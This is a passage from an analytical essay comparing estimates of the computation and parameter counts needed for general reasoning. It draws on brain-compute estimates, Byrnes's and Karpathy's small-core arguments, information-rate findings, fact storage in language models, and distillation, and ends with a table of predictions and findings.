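Moravec and Drexler estimate that their chosen tasks need the same amount of computation, and their totals differ a hundredfold only because they assign those tasks different shares of the brain. Moravec's total also depends on the unit he uses to scale up from the retina to the brain. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would lower his total to 10¹². *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version of the calculation that scaled by neurons and came to 10¹³.

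The last step of all three calculations is to divide by a share of the brain. This is valid only if the tissue used for planning and arguing needs as much computation, per unit of volume or per cell, as the tissue used for seeing and hearing. That is a reasonable guess if the cortex is largely uniform, but the uniformity is most doubtful in the frontal areas that neuroscientists associate with planning.

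The image estimate compares a network that only labels still pictures with the visual cortex, which does much more, and the estimate's author concluded that the comparison doesn't hold up. The estimate also counts only the first visual area, although recognising an object involves several later ones. Counting those would make the share of the brain larger and the estimated total smaller.

### Carlsmith's range

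Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and preferred a method that counts the signals crossing synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) throughout the brain, rather than starting from a perceptual task. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

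Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates that take the computation needed to copy one brain region and scale it up to the whole brain. A program may copy only part of what the region does, so the estimate could be far too low. Neuroscientists don't fully know what the visual cortex does, and the retina may be too unlike the rest of the brain to represent it. Some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, though he considered them weak evidence.

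His range includes two of the three estimates in the table. That agreement isn't very impressive, since the range spans a factor of 10,000.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be *enough*, given the right software. In 2020 a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but nobody had a program that made it think like a person. The brain estimates make the perception view feasible in terms of computing power but no more likely to be true, because a machine could use the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one very wide pass, a loop or a search.

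Estimates based on parameter counts are larger. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) optimistically assumes that scale is all one needs, and suggests that 10 to 100 trillion parameters may well be enough, though with a lot of uncertainty. The top of that range is about the number of synapses in a human brain.

However, synapses don't seem to correspond to a fixed number of parameters. The main language areas take up roughly 6% of the cortex and have about a trillion synapses, and the largest language models already have about that many parameters. The visual areas have several trillion synapses, yet CoAtNet-7 recognises images very well with 2.5 billion parameters. An estimate of parameters per synapse based on vision would therefore be hundreds of times smaller than one based on language. The gap may reflect better engineering in image networks, or just how much of vision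 they leave out.

### A small core that nobody has found

On the view that reasoning has mechanisms of its own, quite a small network might be enough for general reasoning if it had the right mechanism, but no network that anyone could afford would be large enough without it.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that more scale will never give it to them. He thinks a system that had it could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets.

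The human genome is good evidence that a compact learning procedure exists, but weaker evidence that a trained reasoning system can be small, because the brain it builds has about 100 trillion synapses and then spends twenty years learning.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that people have already worked out how to build such a system and spent a few years making it efficient.

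Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the low end, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second, at 1 FLOP each. He then cuts the total by perhaps a factor of 100, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take far less computation than simulating the cells that run it. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in an instant but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He admits that he can't justify the exact factor. His very conservative upper limit is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10¹³.

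The memory estimate is the shakier half of the argument. Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of information found in a language model, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He stood by his headline estimate, although 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the card.

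A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objected that brain activity is sparse, meaning only a small part of the network is active at any moment. A graphics card gets near its top speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number, so it might run a brain-like program far more slowly than the totals suggest.

Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute scale. He describes this principle as "not strictly necessary" but very good at saving computation. If researchers do this, a large enough system without the principle would still reason, and the dispute with the scaling view is about how much computation reasoning takes.

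The prediction that language models will never reach general reasoning is harder to defend than it was in 2025. Byrnes argued then that a simple core of general reasoning could stay undiscovered for decades, just as the Riemann hypothesis might have an elegant proof nobody had found. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean community certified the proof. But Alpöge guided the work, so it doesn't meet Byrnes's test, which requires an AI to carry out a large project with no human help, such as building a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue.

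Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, also expects a small core, for a different reason. He thinks today's models are large mainly because their training text is terrible. A random page from the training data is more likely to be stock tickers and junk than a good newspaper article, and most of a model's parameters go into memorising it. Without that memorised text, what he calls a "cognitive core" might need only about a billion parameters. It could think and plan, detect when it lacked a fact, and look it up. Karpathy expects such a model in about twenty years.

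Karpathy's interviewer asked why the system shouldn't be far smaller, given how fast models had been shrinking. Karpathy answered that a system probably needs a billion parameters to do anything interesting, and that having to look everything up would be tiresome. His estimate is a guess about rubbish in the training data and doesn't require a new mechanism, so a supporter of reasoning through written steps could accept it too.

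### The puzzle of ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist copies two words a second, or about ten characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. The rate is about the same when people only have to look, as speed-cubers do when they memorise a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second.

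The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain needs many neurons to process this input. It is much less clear why it needs billions more to choose what to do with the small amount of information that remains, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

Cognitive tasks don't obviously need much hardware either. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings about how monkeys make simple decisions. A fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies, yet people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

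Some of this supports the perception view. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, and the two look much alike under the microscope. By Byrnes's figures, the visual cortex makes up 18% of the neocortex, so the neocortex is less than six times the size of its visual part. If the brain is a good guide, general reasoning needs a small multiple of the hardware that vision needs. But because the prefrontal and visual areas look so similar, Zheng and Meister suspect that neuroscientists have missed a principle that lets similar circuits do such different jobs.

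Part of the puzzle may come from comparing output with computation. A chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves every second outputs 5 bits per second, whether it examines a hundred positions or a hundred million, so a low output rate doesn't prove that little computation was done. Still, even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, so the spare neurons probably aren't running an enormous conscious search.

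Zheng and Meister guess that the prefrontal cortex might have thousands of small modules for brief subtasks, plus the machinery to route information between them, though they call this very speculative. Making tea, for example, takes 45 such subtasks, and a driver switches between the road, the mirrors and the dashboard several times a minute.

Another possibility is that brains need the extra capacity for learning. At 10 bits per second, someone who lived to 100 and never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds at most 0.8. The brain's synapses could hold about 50,000 gigabytes. In a correction to his hardware estimate, Byrnes suggests that a learner uses spare capacity to track vast numbers of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one builds up. That would also explain why engineers often get a better small network by training a large one and compressing it than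 by training a small one from the start. If so, learning to reason would require a system the size of the brain, but a system that had already learned could be much smaller.

### Paying in time instead of parameters

On the written-steps view, a network only has to be large enough to take one good step, because it can then take as many steps as the problem needs. The small model in the first table makes up for its size by running longer, so its user waits 200 seconds instead of two.

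That is still little computation by the standard of the brain estimates. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten minutes of human thought takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to generate three million tokens.

A model can also use the extra time to make up for unreliable steps. Suppose it gets each step right 90% of the time and a problem takes 100 steps. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 1 in 38,000. If the model works out each step nine times and keeps the most common result, each step is right 99.9% of the time and the whole solution is right 91% of the time. This takes nine times as much text and no extra parameters.

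But writing more can make up for a smaller network only to a point. The calculation treats the nine attempts as independent, though a network often makes the same mistake every time. It also assumes that each step has two possible results and that the model is usually right. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of nine attempts lowers that to 27%. Below some size, a network that writes more just makes more mistakes, so on this view general reasoning still needs a moderately large network.

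### How much room facts take up

Extra time doesn't help a model recall a fact it never stored. In controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu found that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by his estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Other researchers estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter.

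If a person lived to 100 without sleeping, as Zheng and Meister suppose, the information they took in plus their genome would come to about 38 billion bits. By these numbers, those bits would fit in 10 to 20 billion parameters. That is thousands of times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, and far fewer than the largest language models have.

Real models use the extra space to store obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of right answers by about 16 percentage points. Letting models reason at length before answering added only about 2 points, and nothing on the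 most obscure questions. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

Newer models scored no better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Li compares that with the "Densing Law", a finding by other researchers that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the law applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The actual trend was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

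Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into smaller models but facts can't. The claim about facts has good support. The claim about reasoning relies on the Densing Law, under which the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves every 3.5 months. That would be more than a thousandfold saving over three years, but Li's own example shows only a tenfold saving, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad exam. MMLU also tests a good deal of textbook knowledge, which by Allen-Zhu's figures fits in 7 billion parameters anyway.

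Even so, a large model's parameter count is evidently a poor measure of what reasoning needs, because many of its parameters store facts such as museum opening dates. Karpathy's core would leave such facts out and do worse on questions about them. On Li's trend, a model with a billion parameters would answer about 48 fewer of every 100 such questions than one with a trillion, and would have to look those answers up. Looking up a museum's opening date is easy, but lookup is harder to rely on when a chemist needs a half-remembered reaction to suggest an idea, since nobody can look up a fact without first suspecting that it matters.

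### Small models and their teachers

Small models have become much better at reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 with about 20 billion parameters, does better than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had more than a trillion. But gpt-oss-20b reasons in text before answering, which GPT-4 had no special training to do, so it needs fewer parameters partly because it generates more text.

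Cai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3.5-4B allow a cleaner comparison, because the two versions of the model are almost the same size and differ only a little in training and design. The 4.2-billion-parameter model solves more than 90% of GSM8K's school maths problems when it writes out its steps, while their version with a carried state solved 21% when it had to answer at once. At 50 tokens a second, such a model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is less than any of the brain estimates above, although school maths is much narrower than general reasoning.

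Looping also reduces the number of parameters a model needs, as ByteDance's Ouro models showed. The 7-million-parameter puzzle solvers are far smaller, but each can solve only one kind of puzzle.

Karpathy says nearly all good small models learned from larger ones, and he expects his billion-parameter core to do the same. In some experiments, including those of Yue and colleagues, distillation helps more than practice alone. The small chess transformer likewise depended on Stockfish's evaluations.

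The training compute of a small model should therefore include some of its teacher's. If the small model in the first table learned from the large one, the pair took about a hundred times as much training compute as the small one alone. Developers can spread the teacher's compute over many students, and each student still takes little compute to run. But a student's size is evidence only of how compactly a network can store a skill that a larger system has already learned, not of whether a network that small could have learned the skill by itself.

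People learn to reason from far less text than either model. Someone who read without a break for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10 billion words, a thousandth of what the hypothetical models read. Twenty years of brain activity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the large model's training. Byrnes says that raising an engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work, while one estimate puts the ratio of training to use for AI at several hundred million. He takes the difference as a sign that brains use another kind of algorithm. Others say the human ratio is low because people die early, and that a brain this size might keep benefiting from study for millions of years if its owner lived that long.

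### Predictions and findings

| View | Prediction about size | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-like computation at scale | Hardware equal to a brain, at 10¹² to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, is enough | Hardware in this range is cheap and runs useful reasoning models, but they write out their steps |
| Perception-like computation at scale | Reasoning keeps improving with parameters, perhaps up to 10 to 100 trillion | Recall of obscure facts follows size closely; on reasoning tests, small new models often match large old ones |
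| Mechanisms of its own | Without the mechanism, no practical size is enough | Language models have helped to prove famous theorems, though with text, tools and human guidance |
| Mechanisms of its own | With the mechanism, a billion parameters or one gaming card may be enough | Tiny looped networks solve single kinds of puzzle; nobody has built a general reasoner that small |
| Mechanisms through written steps | A moderately large network can replace parameters with running time | A 4-billion-parameter model solves over 90% of school maths problems with steps, and a close variant 21% without; steps hardly help with recall |
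| Mechanisms through written steps | Much of the cost lies in the length of the text | True of running costs, but small models also depend on the training of larger ones |
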